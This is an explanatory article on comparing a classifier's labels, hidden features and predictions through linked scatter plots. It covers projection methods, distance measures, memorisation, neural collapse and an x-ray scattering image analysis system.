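# Comparing a neural network's labels, hidden features and predictions in linked scatter plots

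## Labels, hidden features, predictions and how they are plotted

A classifier is a computer program that assigns items to categories. For example, it might sort photographs by whether they show a dog, or x-ray images of materials by whether the pattern contains a ring. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Once a network has processed an item, that item has three descriptions: the label people gave it, the numbers the network computed internally, and the network's prediction. Researchers in visual analytics, a field that combines computation with interactive graphics, draw each kind of description as a scatter plot with one dot per item. They link the plots so that selecting dots in one highlights the same items in the others. A photograph that lies among the dogs in one plot and among the cats in another is worth checking, because the label or the prediction may be wrong, or the plot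 may be misleading.

### From one image to three vectors

Engineers train such a classifier on items whose labels they already know, instead of writing its rules by hand. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering* (Garcia, Telea and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as a function that also predicts correctly on new inputs.

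The network consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, write the sum for neuron $j$ as

$$z_j = b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\, a_k ,$$

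where $a_k$ is the output of neuron $k$ in the preceding layer. A common choice for the fixed function is $\max(0, z_j)$, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer, and its activations for one item, written as a list, make up a vector.

In an invented example, a photograph of a street is labelled for three attributes: car, bicycle and dog. The person who labelled it saw a car and a dog but no bicycle, so its label vector is $(1, 0, 1)$. The network's last hidden layer has only four neurons in this example, and the photograph's pixels produce the activations $(2.0,\ 0.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.5)$ there. That list is the feature vector, and its entries have no names. Training determined what each neuron responds to, and a person can only guess at it afterwards by looking at which images produce high values.

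The final layer turns the feature vector into one score per attribute. If the weights for "bicycle" are $0.5, 1.0, 0.4, 0.2$ and the bias is $-1.0$, the sum is $1.0 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 - 1.0 = 0.5$. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps this sum to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.62. If the sums for "car" and "dog", each with its own weights, are 2.2 and $-1.0$, their scores are 0.90 and 0.27. The prediction vector is $(0.90,\ 0.62,\ 0.27)$.

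This photograph is multi-label, meaning it can have several labels at once. The sigmoid suits it because each score is computed independently. When every item belongs to exactly one class, designers usually use the softmax function instead, $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which makes the scores add up to 1. Softmax would turn the same three sums into 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03, so a high score for the car lowers the score for the dog.

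*Interactive Visual Study of Multiple Attributes Learning Model of X-Ray Scattering Images* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for these images in which the label and prediction vectors have 17 entries each and the feature vector has 2,048. Practitioners often call a feature vector an embedding.

### Counting errors

Scoring a prediction requires turning it into a decision, usually with a cut-off of 0.5 for multi-label data. Applying this cut-off to the predictions for the street photograph gives three decisions.

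| Attribute | Label | Score | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0.90 | present | true positive |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0.62 | present | false positive |
| Dog | 1 | 0.27 | absent | false negative |

If the bicycle had scored 0.30, the outcome would have been a true negative, because the bicycle would have been absent from both the label and the decision. "True" and "false" here mean that the decision agrees or disagrees with the label. If the labeller overlooked a bicycle behind the car, the network's decision is right, but the table still lists it as an error.

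Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the labels, here one in three. It can be misleadingly high when an attribute is rare. If five photographs in a hundred contain a dog, a network that never predicts a dog is 95% accurate on that attribute. People therefore also compute precision, the share of predicted dogs that match the labels, and recall, the share of labelled dogs that the network predicts, which is zero for a network that never predicts a dog.

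When each item has one class, a confusion matrix gives more detail. This table has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds a count of items. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal. A large number in row "3", column "5" means that the network often misclassifies threes as fives. With ten classes, the table has 90 cells off the diagonal. Rauber and colleagues count 45 values even after merging the two directions of each confusion, and they find the table hard to inspect.

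All these measures are totals, so a cell that counts 40 misread threes doesn't show which images they are or whether they have anything in common. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) cites a network that estimated how many people live in an area from satellite images. The areas with large errors included an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, which all have many buildings and signs of activity but no registered residents. Someone had to look at the individual places to find this pattern, because an average error would not have shown it. The materials scientists whom Huang and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem. They had precision, recall and accuracy for each attribute but no way to get from those figures to groups of images.

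### Projecting the vectors onto a plane

Each item has its own three vectors, so they keep information about individual items that the totals discard. But a vector with 2,048 entries is a point in 2,048-dimensional space, which nobody can view directly. A projection is a two-dimensional layout of such points, meant to preserve some of their arrangement. It cannot preserve all of it. For example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Projection methods therefore differ in which parts of the arrangement they lose.

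Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the plainest of them. It finds the direction in the high-dimensional space along which the items spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it. With $\bar{x}$ for the average vector and $u_1$, $u_2$ for the two directions, item $x_i$ lands at

$$y_i = \big(u_1 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x}),\ \ u_2 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big).$$

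PCA plots the data along the two directions in which they vary most, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The same data always give the same plot, apart from mirror images. *Embedding Comparator* (2019), which presents a tool for comparing sets of embeddings, uses PCA by default for this reason and because it preserves the large-scale arrangement of the data. PCA is weaker at showing small-scale arrangement, because two items that differ only in directions perpendicular to $u_1$ and $u_2$ land on the same point, however far apart they were in the original data.

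Most systems of this kind use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which has the opposite priority. It is designed to keep near neighbours close and gives much less weight to large distances. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) builds the method in the following steps.

It begins by turning distances in the original space into neighbour probabilities. Centre a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of width $\sigma_i$ on item $i$ and draw a neighbour at random, with closer items more likely. The chance of drawing item $j$ is

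$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

The width should be small where items crowd together and large where they are sparse, so each item gets its own. The user sets only one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that satisfies

$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

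Perplexity works as a smoothed count of neighbours. If the probability were spread evenly over 30 items and zero for the rest, the perplexity would be 30. Typical settings range from 5 to 50.

Next the method averages the two probabilities for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of items. An outlier's own neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far it is from the other items, so including them in the average ensures that its position on the plane still matters.

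The plane needs similarities too, and here van der Maaten and Hinton departed from the older method they were improving, which had a Gaussian on both sides. They took a Student-t curve with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}} .$$

The reason is that a plane has far less space at moderate distances than a ten-dimensional region does, so a layout that gets the small distances right must place moderately distant items too far out. With a Gaussian, the many weak attractions on those items then pull everything towards the middle and close the gaps between clusters. The Student-t curve falls off more slowly. Without the denominators, a Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ drops to one hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 2.1, and the Student-t curve does so at about 9.9. Two items with low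 similarity can therefore sit far apart on the plane without any force pulling them back together.

Last comes the cost, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

The cost $C$ is deliberately asymmetric. If two points are close in the original data but drawn far apart, they add a lot to $C$, because a large $p_{ij}$ is divided by a small $q_{ij}$. If two points are far apart in the original data but drawn close together, they add little, because their term is multiplied by a small $p_{ij}$. The program scatters the dots at random near the centre, then repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers $C$. Two dots attract each other when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and repel each other when it is smaller. Because the start is random, two runs can produce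 different pictures, which is one of several ways a t-SNE plot can mislead.

The method does not use labels to place the dots. Van der Maaten and Hinton used the classes only to colour them, so a patch of one colour is evidence about the vectors and not something the method put there. On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, the ten classes separated almost perfectly, and most of the dots in the wrong cluster were malformed digits that are hard to read. They also tested a variant of the method that draws on all 60,000 images in the collection. Assigning each digit the class of its nearest neighbour gave an error of 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two plotted coordinates. For that data set, at least, the plot kept nearly all of the information that separates the classes.

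The original t-SNE algorithm compares every item with every other, which becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 items. *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (van der Maaten, 2014) reduced the computation for $N$ items from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$, which makes it practical to plot millions of items.

UMAP is closely related to t-SNE. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive it from topology, but its computation is similar to that of t-SNE. It connects each item to its nearest neighbours, weights the connections by closeness, and lets the dots attract and repel one another until the layout matches those connections. The method minimises a cross-entropy, whose second term directly penalises drawing non-neighbours close together. Users mainly set the number of neighbours and the minimum spacing of the dots. McInnes and colleagues report that UMAP produces plots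 as good as those of t-SNE in less time and "arguably" preserves more of the global arrangement.

### Linking the plots

Projecting the label, feature and prediction vectors separately gives a label view, a feature view and a prediction view. The three layouts are independent, so an item whose dot is at the top left of one view may be anywhere in another. Printed side by side, the views are nearly useless for comparison because a reader can't find the same item in two views.

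Visual analytics systems can connect these plots. The computer does the heavy calculation, and a person steers the analysis through interactive graphics, moving between overview and detail. Linked views are several displays of the same items in which a selection made in one appears in all. Users usually select with a lasso, drawing a freehand loop around the dots they want. Suppose a user lassoes the dots around the street photograph in the prediction view, all of which have high scores for car and bicycle. In the label view, the highlighted dots might fall into two groups, depending on whether their labels include bicycle. The items without that label are false positives for bicycle, and the user can open their images to see what they share.

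Selecting individual dots is useful even within a single plot. Rauber and colleagues projected the hidden activations of networks trained to read house numbers and noticed that each digit formed two clusters. Both clusters had the same label, but viewing the images behind individual dots showed that one held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds. They then converted the images to outlines, which removes this difference, and repeated the experiment. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points from 77.38% for a simple network, but by only 0.65 points from 93.76% for a stronger one. The discovery needed neither a label view nor a prediction view, though a confusion matrix would not have revealed it.

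### From figure to tool

Plots of hidden activations began as figures in papers. In *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, Duch drew training items as points in the hidden space of networks that solved small logical problems. *DeCAF* (2013), a paper on reusing a trained network's features for new tasks, used t-SNE plots coloured by category as evidence that the features carry meaning. As late as January 2017, Rauber and colleagues wrote that such projections mostly served "illustrative purposes", though interactive tools were already appearing. In *Embedding Projector* (2016), Smilkov, Reif and colleagues called static views inadequate for exploring high-dimensional data and released a web application with PCA and t-SNE, in which clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours. In *ActiVis* (2017), Kahng described a system of coordinated views of neuron activations, developed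 with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook and deployed there. Other tools compare two embeddings of the same items; *WizMap* (2023) lists three of them. Scale has since become less of an obstacle. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents an open-source tool that draws millions of points in real time, next to linked views of each item's other recorded data.

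## What distance means in each of the three spaces

A projection arranges dots by the distances between vectors, so nearness in a plot can mean no more than nearness in the space behind it. In what follows, "distance" is Euclidean distance unless another measure is named. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, and standard t-SNE uses it:

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - x'_k)^2}.$$

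### Labels

When every item has exactly one class, its label vector contains a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Items of the same class have identical vectors, and items of different classes are always $\sqrt{2}$ apart because their vectors differ in two entries. A collection of 60,000 handwritten digits therefore has only ten distinct label vectors, and the vector for a three is as far from the vector for a five as from the vector for a one.

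t-SNE draws these data as ten blobs. All members of a class are at distance zero from one another, so they share the neighbour probability equally. If a class has many more members than the perplexity, the search for $\sigma_i$ drives the width towards zero, and items of other classes get almost no probability. Nothing then attracts one blob to another, and the random start largely decides where each one ends up. It means nothing that two blobs are neighbours or that a dot lies at the edge of its blob. Such a label view is useful for selecting a class, but a list of class names would do that equally well.

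With several yes/no attributes per item, the label view does carry information. Each attribute on which two label vectors differ adds 1 to the squared distance, and each match adds 0, so

$$\lVert y - y'\rVert^2 = \text{number of attributes on which the labels differ}.$$

The number of attributes on which two label vectors differ is called the Hamming distance, and its square root is the Euclidean distance. The street photograph, labelled $(1, 0, 1)$ for car, bicycle and dog, is at Euclidean distance 1 from a photograph that also has a bicycle, and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ from one that has only a bicycle. Seventeen attributes allow $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ label vectors. Two groups can be near each other because their labels are similar.

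The count gives every attribute the same weight, which may not suit the data. The 17 attributes that Huang and colleagues use include visible patterns such as rings and halos, the structure of the material, and the type of beamstop, which blocks the direct x-ray beam. Replacing a linear beamstop with a circular one changes two entries, as does losing both a ring and a halo. Differences in attributes that go together are also counted twice. Huang and colleagues give "high orders" and "many rings" as an example. This pair adds two to the distance between an image with both attributes and an image with neither, even if a scientist would call that one difference.

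Hamming distance also treats a shared absence like a shared presence. Two images that have one attribute each, and not the same one, differ on two attributes. Two images with eight attributes each, seven of them in common, also differ on two. The Jaccard distance divides the number of differences by the number of attributes that at least one of the images has, so it is 2/2 = 1 for the first pair and 2/9 ≈ 0.22 for the second.

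### Predictions

A prediction vector has one entry per attribute, like a label vector, but its entries are scores between 0 and 1. When the network is confident about every attribute, the scores are close to 0 or 1, so the prediction vector lies close to one of the possible label vectors. Distances between confident predictions are therefore nearly the same as distances between labels. The distance between an item's prediction and its own label is also meaningful, because both vectors have entries for the same attributes. For the street photograph, with scores $(0.90, 0.62, 0.27)$, that distance is 0.96, most of it due to the bicycle and the dog.

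A designer can plot the raw outputs, the sums $z$ that enter the sigmoid (also called logits), instead of the scores. The two plots differ because the sigmoid saturates, or flattens out, towards 0 and 1. Raw outputs of $-0.5$ and $0.5$ become scores of 0.38 and 0.62, a difference of 0.24. Raw outputs of 4 and 8 are four times as far apart, but their scores are 0.982 and 0.9997, which differ by less than 0.02. A plot of scores therefore packs together the items with confident predictions and spreads out those with uncertain ones. A plot of raw outputs can show structure among the items with confident predictions, though some of that structure has no effect on any decision.

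With softmax, distances between raw outputs can include shifts that have no effect on the scores. Adding 5 to all three of the street photograph's raw outputs leaves its softmax scores unchanged but moves the vector of raw outputs by $5\sqrt{3} \approx 8.7$. Subtracting the average of an item's raw outputs from each one before plotting removes this shift.

Neither version accounts for the cut-off. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.02 apart but lead to opposite decisions, while 0.51 and 0.99 are 0.48 apart and lead to the same decision. With 17 attributes, two items could receive opposite decisions on every one and still be only $0.02\sqrt{17} \approx 0.08$ apart. Users need colour or some other mark, in addition to position, to see decisions in a prediction view.

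### Features

Feature vectors are harder to interpret because their entries have no names or fixed units. Suppose an engineer multiplies one hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. If the neuron's activation function is $\max(0, z)$, its activation becomes ten times as large and the network's predictions don't change. But the neuron's contribution to every squared distance becomes a hundred times as large, so the feature view may look quite different. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would remove this effect, but it would also exaggerate small differences in neurons that hardly vary.

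Distances between hidden features also depend on the layer they come from. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a tool that draws a scatter plot for any chosen layer of an image network. Early layers typically detect edges and textures, and later ones detect more complex things such as a dog's head. Two photographs taken on grass could therefore be neighbours in an early layer even if only one shows a dog. Huang and colleagues use the last hidden layer after average pooling, which averages each feature over the positions in the image, so the resulting vector records how strongly each feature is present but not where. The scientists who tried their system also wanted to see other layers.

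Some tools compare features by cosine distance instead, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(h, h') = 1 - \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\, \lVert h'\rVert}.$$

If all feature vectors have the same length $r$, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance hardly matters, because $\lVert h - h'\rVert^2 = 2r^2\, d_{\cos}(h,h')$ and both measures rank an item's neighbours in the same order. When lengths vary, two items at cosine distance zero can get different predictions. For example, halving the street photograph's features, $(2.0, 0.0, 1.0, 0.5)$, leaves their direction unchanged, so the cosine distance between the original and halved features is zero. But the bias of $-1.0$ is not halved, so the sum for "bicycle" falls from 0.5 to $-0.25$ and the score from 0.62 to 0.44, which changes the prediction from present to absent. Two items at Euclidean distance zero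 always get the same prediction, and a small Euclidean distance limits how much their predictions can differ.

### How features constrain predictions

The limit follows from the form of the final layer. With sigmoid outputs, the prediction vector is

$$p = \operatorname{sigmoid}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights with one row per attribute and $b$ holds the biases. For two items with features $h$ and $h'$, the biases cancel when one subtracts the raw outputs, leaving $z - z' = W(h - h')$. Let $\lVert W\rVert$ be the largest factor by which multiplying by $W$ can lengthen a vector (its spectral norm). Then

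$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \le \lVert W\rVert\, \lVert h - h'\rVert .$$

Next comes the sigmoid. Its slope at score $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than $\tfrac14$, the value at $p = 0.5$. Two scores can therefore differ by at most a quarter of the difference between their raw outputs. Combining the two steps gives

$$\lVert p - p'\rVert \le \tfrac14\, \lVert W\rVert\, \lVert h - h'\rVert .$$

For a single attribute, its row of weights, $w$, takes the place of $W$. The same argument works for softmax, with $\tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac14$.

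If two items get opposite decisions on an attribute, the cut-off of 0.5 lies between their scores, so both scores must be within $\tfrac14 \lVert w\rVert\, \lVert h - h'\rVert$ of 0.5. Items that are close in features can therefore get opposite decisions only if both scores are near the cut-off. What counts as close depends on the weights, so a user has to compute $\lVert w\rVert$. Raw outputs give a tighter bound on the distance in features. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 correspond to raw outputs 5.9 apart, so with $\lVert w\rVert = 4$ the two items must be at least 1.47 apart in features. The scores alone show only that they are at least 0.9 apart.

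Items far apart in features can still get identical predictions, because some feature differences have no effect on the final layer's output. An example with two features and one attribute shows both effects. It uses $w = (4, 0)$ and $b = -2$, so only the first feature affects the prediction.

| Item | Features | Raw output | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 3) | −0.4 | 0.40 | absent |
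| B | (0.6, 3) | 0.4 | 0.60 | present |
| C | (0.6, 9) | 0.4 | 0.60 | present |

A and B are 0.2 apart. By the bound, their scores can differ by at most $\tfrac14 \times 4 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, and they differ by nearly that much, 0.197, because they lie on either side of the cut-off, where the sigmoid is steepest. B and C are 6 apart but have exactly the same score. In a feature view, B would appear next to A and far from C, although B and C get the same decision. Cosine distance also places B closer to A, at an angle of about 3.7 degrees, than to C, at about 7.5 degrees.

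The x-ray network has far more room for differences of this kind because its final layer turns 2,048 features into 17 raw outputs, so the features can change in at least 2,031 independent directions without affecting any prediction. The scientists working with Huang and colleagues found images with big rings and images with small rings in separate parts of the feature view, though both groups have the attribute "ring". They expected that adding more fully connected layers might help bring such groups together. But a single layer can already give both groups the same score if the difference in ring size lies in directions orthogonal to the "ring" weights, so a gap in the feature view is not a sign of a fault in the classifier.

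They also found images that lay close together in the feature view but received different predictions for the type of beamstop. If the scores for these images are near 0.5, a small difference in features is enough to explain the different predictions. If the scores are near 0 and 1, the bound implies that either the weights are large or the feature vectors are further apart than their dots.

### Memorised labels

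The bound holds for any item, but it can't show whether the features reflect the item's content or the label it had during training. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment on *CIFAR-10*, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which all the training labels were replaced with random ones. The network still learned to reproduce every label, with the same training settings as with the original labels. On new photographs its error was 90%, the same as random guessing. The network had memorised the labels item by item. In linked views of the training items, its predictions would have matched the labels perfectly even though the labels were random.

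Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained small networks on handwritten digits after giving some of the digits wrong labels. They write that such a network tends to learn the consistent patterns in the data first and to fit the wrong labels only later. A wrong label can therefore disagree with the network's prediction early in training and match it later.

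One might therefore plot the training items using a copy of the network saved early in training, but this works only if the network learns the correct labels first, which doesn't always happen. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that learned wrong labels faster than correct ones from the start, both on arithmetic problems and on handwritten digits. These experiments used full-batch training, in which every weight update uses the entire training set, whereas most training uses small random batches. Even when an early copy does help, the right time to save it depends on the data and the training method.

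### Neural collapse

Long training also changes the feature space itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three kinds of image network on seven standard data sets and kept training after the networks classified practically all training images correctly. With $\mu_c$ for the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes, they observed four trends, which they named neural collapse:

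- The features of each training item move towards the average of its class, so differences within a class fade.
- The class averages become equally distant from $\mu_G$ and spread out as evenly as possible. Seen from $\mu_G$, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, which is about 96 degrees for ten classes.
- The final layer's weights for class $c$ line up with $\mu_c - \mu_G$.
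- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class whose average is nearest in Euclidean distance.

Papyan and colleagues prove, for two standard descriptions of the best final layer, that the last two properties follow from the first two. The nearest-average rule comes from expanding the square:

$$\lVert h - \mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h - \mu_G\rVert^2 - 2(\mu_c - \mu_G)\cdot(h - \mu_G) + \lVert \mu_c - \mu_G\rVert^2 .$$

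The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last, because all class averages are equally far from $\mu_G$. The class with the nearest average is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term. If the weights are proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$ and the biases are suitable, that class also has the highest raw output.

Single-class labels have the same geometry. Once their average is subtracted, the ten label vectors are also equally long, with angles of about 96 degrees between them. Under complete collapse, the feature view of the training items matches the label view, with one point per class and all points equally far apart. This removes any subgroups within a class, such as the light and dark digits that Rauber and colleagues found in their plots.

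Features can also collapse when the labels are wrong. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that when networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, the features collapsed around the averages of the random classes once the networks were large enough to memorise the labels. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" would then sit among the other images labelled "cat" in all three views, so comparing the views would not expose the error.

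Real networks are usually somewhere on the way. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires long training beyond zero error, but the trend appears earlier. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measure how far it has gone with a simple ratio:

$$V = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h_i - \mu_{y_i}\rVert^2 \text{ over items}}{\text{average of } \lVert \mu_c - \mu_G\rVert^2 \text{ over classes}},$$

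where $y_i$ is the class of item $i$. A value near zero means that the items hardly differ from their class averages. In a small preliminary experiment with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found that the last layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites later work that likewise found weaker collapse in intermediate layers. An earlier layer may therefore preserve more of the variety within a class, though the simple bound on predictions no longer applies there.

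For multi-label data the pattern is less settled. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, found that items with several labels gather at a scaled average of the corresponding single-label groups. For example, photographs labelled both "car" and "dog" would lie in a direction between those with only a car and those with only a dog. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*, prove that equal averaging is a special case. When some labels are rarer than others or tend to occur together, the weights in the average depend on how often each class occurs. Both results concern a loss based on softmax, whereas the x-ray network adds up a separate sigmoid loss for each attribute, so they are at most a guide to how its features behave. The x-ray network also had not memorised all the images in the plots. Of 54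 images labelled "ring", "many rings" and "strong scattering", it detected all three attributes in only 34.

### Held-out items

Plotting held-out items, which were not used in training, avoids this problem because the network cannot have memorised their labels. If the mislabelled dog is held out, a good network will place it among the dogs in the feature view and predict "dog", while the label view will still show it among the cats.

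Hui and colleagues trained several networks on five image collections until the training error was zero and the loss nearly so. $V$ fell to low values on the training items, in some cases close to zero, but stayed much higher on the test items in every case. They argue that complete collapse onto the correct class averages is implausible for new items, because it would have to occur even after training on ten examples, and anyone could then get the best possible classification of a new image from its features. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 photographs, the test items became more tightly grouped and the training items less so. Tight clusters of training items are therefore poor evidence that a network separates the classes well.

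Wrong training labels still affect the held-out features indirectly. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pairs of classes with between 2.5% and 40% of the labels corrupted. The more a network had memorised, the looser the clusters of test items became. To memorise a wrong label, the network has to move an item away from others that look like it, which makes it treat similar new items less consistently. Overlapping groups in a held-out feature view may therefore come from errors in the training labels, even if the images are easy to tell apart.

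The features still contain some information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, classified test items using hidden activations from networks that had memorised wrong labels. Their method represents each class by the main directions in which its training features vary, then picks the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the new item's features. As training continued, this method's accuracy in the best layers usually fell less than the networks' own test accuracy. In many cases, replacing the final layer's weights with ones computed from the features improved the network's predictions without further training. A held-out feature view can therefore group items by true class even where the prediction view has become unreliable.

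Holding items out of training protects against random labelling errors much better than against consistent ones. Baygorrea and Gomes found almost no sign of memorisation on test digits with newly drawn wrong labels, as expected when the errors depend on nothing in the image except its class. But if labellers regularly overlook bicycles behind cars, a network can learn to predict "no bicycle" for such scenes. Its predictions for new photographs of this kind will then match the equally wrong labels.

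Cross-validation lets a user examine a whole collection this way. The user splits the items into, say, five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts, so that every item gets a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. The five sets of prediction vectors can share one plot because entry 3 means "dog" in all of them. Each network needs its own feature view, however, because neuron 3 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 3 in another.

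## Three linked scatter plots: a system for x-ray scattering images

Huang and colleagues drew all three views side by side for one network and about 1,000 x-ray scattering images. The team came from Kent State University, Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, which runs a large x-ray facility.

Two of them, Wei Xu and Kevin Yager, had already worked on a tool that didn't include the network's predictions. *MultiSciView* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2018) linked a scatter plot of x-ray images to histograms for filtering by attribute and to a plot of how the attributes correlate. A year later, Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues (2019) described a first version with all three views in *Visual Understanding of Multiple Attributes Learning Model of X-Ray Scattering Images*, a short paper with two preliminary case studies. They posted the paper on the full system on 3 September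 2020. It appeared in volume 27, issue 2 of *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*, and later papers cite it as either 2020 or 2021.

### The images and their 17 attributes

A scattering experiment sends a narrow x-ray beam through a material and records where the deflected rays land on a detector. The pattern depends on how atoms, molecules or nanoparticles are arranged. Regularly spaced structures deflect rays at particular angles, producing a ring if the ordered regions point in all directions and separate spots if they line up. A modern detector produces 50,000 to 1,000,000 images a day, according to *X-ray Scattering Image Classification Using Deep Learning* (Wang, Yager and colleagues, 2016). At the upper rate, a detector would produce the 1,000 images in the scatter plots in under a minute and a half.

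Wang and colleagues built the classifier that the system displays, and they chose its 17 attributes. They left out rare attributes, which are hard to learn from few examples, and made sure that every image had at least one of the 17. The attributes fall into roughly four groups:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Beam and beamstop | beam off image, circular beamstop, linear beamstop, wedge beamstop |
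| Pattern | ring, many rings, halo, higher orders, diffuse low-q, diffuse high-q, structure factor |
| Material | BCC, FCC, polycrystalline |
| Signal | strong scattering, weak scattering, high background |

The quantity q grows with the angle of deflection, so "diffuse low-q" means a blur near the beam and "diffuse high-q" means a blur further out. Body-centred cubic (BCC) and face-centred cubic (FCC) are two ways of packing particles in a cubic lattice, both with a particle at each corner of the cube. BCC adds one in the middle of the cube, and FCC adds one in the middle of each face.

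Experts had labelled too few real images to train a deep network, so Wang and colleagues wrote a simulator. For each image, it adds up the outputs of a random set of modules. Some modules draw a ring or a halo. Others place virtual particles in a lattice and compute how they would scatter x-rays. The simulator then adds noise, shadows and the gaps found in real detectors. It labels each image automatically, based on the modules used. Yager, Lhermitte and colleagues released a large collection of images made this way in *Dataset of Synthetic X-ray Scattering Images for Classification Using Deep Learning*.

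In 2019 Huang and colleagues took their roughly 1,000 images from that collection, though they also wrote that experts had labelled some of the images and the simulator had labelled the rest. An expert can overlook a faint ring, whereas a simulator records every ring it draws, even one completely hidden by the added noise, and a bug in its code would make its labels systematically wrong. Huang and colleagues did not report in 2019 whether the network had trained on any of the plotted images. If it had, some of the agreement between its predictions and the labels could come from memorisation.

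### The network

The classifier is a modified ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. In a residual network, or ResNet, shortcuts add the input of each small group of layers to the group's output. The layers then only have to learn a correction to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The network shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels. Its last stage before the output produces 2,048 features at each of $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions, and average pooling over the positions reduces these to the feature vector. Wang and colleagues replaced the standard softmax output with 17 sigmoids.

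After training on more than 100,000 images, the network reached a mean average precision of about 77%. This measure evaluates how the network ranks images, without using a cut-off. For one attribute, sort the images by score, highest first. At each image that really has the attribute, compute the precision among the images down to that point, then average these values:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{k \,:\, \text{image } k \text{ has the attribute}} \frac{\text{number of images with the attribute among the first } k}{k},$$

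where $P$ is the number of images with the attribute. If three of five images contain a halo and they rank first, third and fourth, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 \approx 0.81$. The mean over the 17 attributes is the mean average precision.

A value of 77% therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the decisions are correct. If a network gave every image with a halo a score of 0.4 and every other image 0.1, its average precision for halos would be 100%, but it would never detect a halo with a cut-off of 0.5. The system uses that cut-off to count hits and misses, so its counts can look much better or much worse than the average precision.

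The 77% also comes from simulated images that Wang and colleagues had held out of training. An older method, which counts how often typical small patches occur in an image, scored 67.1% on the same test. They also tested on 2,832 real images from 13 measurement runs, which an expert had tagged with 98 attributes. For these, they used the network only to compute features and trained a separate classifier on them for each attribute, rather than testing the network's own 17 scores. This reached 59.5%, compared with 51.5% for features designed by hand. They tested on one whole run at a time, because images from the same run look much more alike than images from different runs. The two results concern different attributes and different classifiers, so the gap between 77% and 59.5% doesn't measure how much performance drops from simulated to real images.

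### Finding a group

Users begin with the three scatter plots. The 2019 version laid them out with t-SNE, and the 2020 version also offers PCA. Filters restrict the plots to images with chosen attributes.

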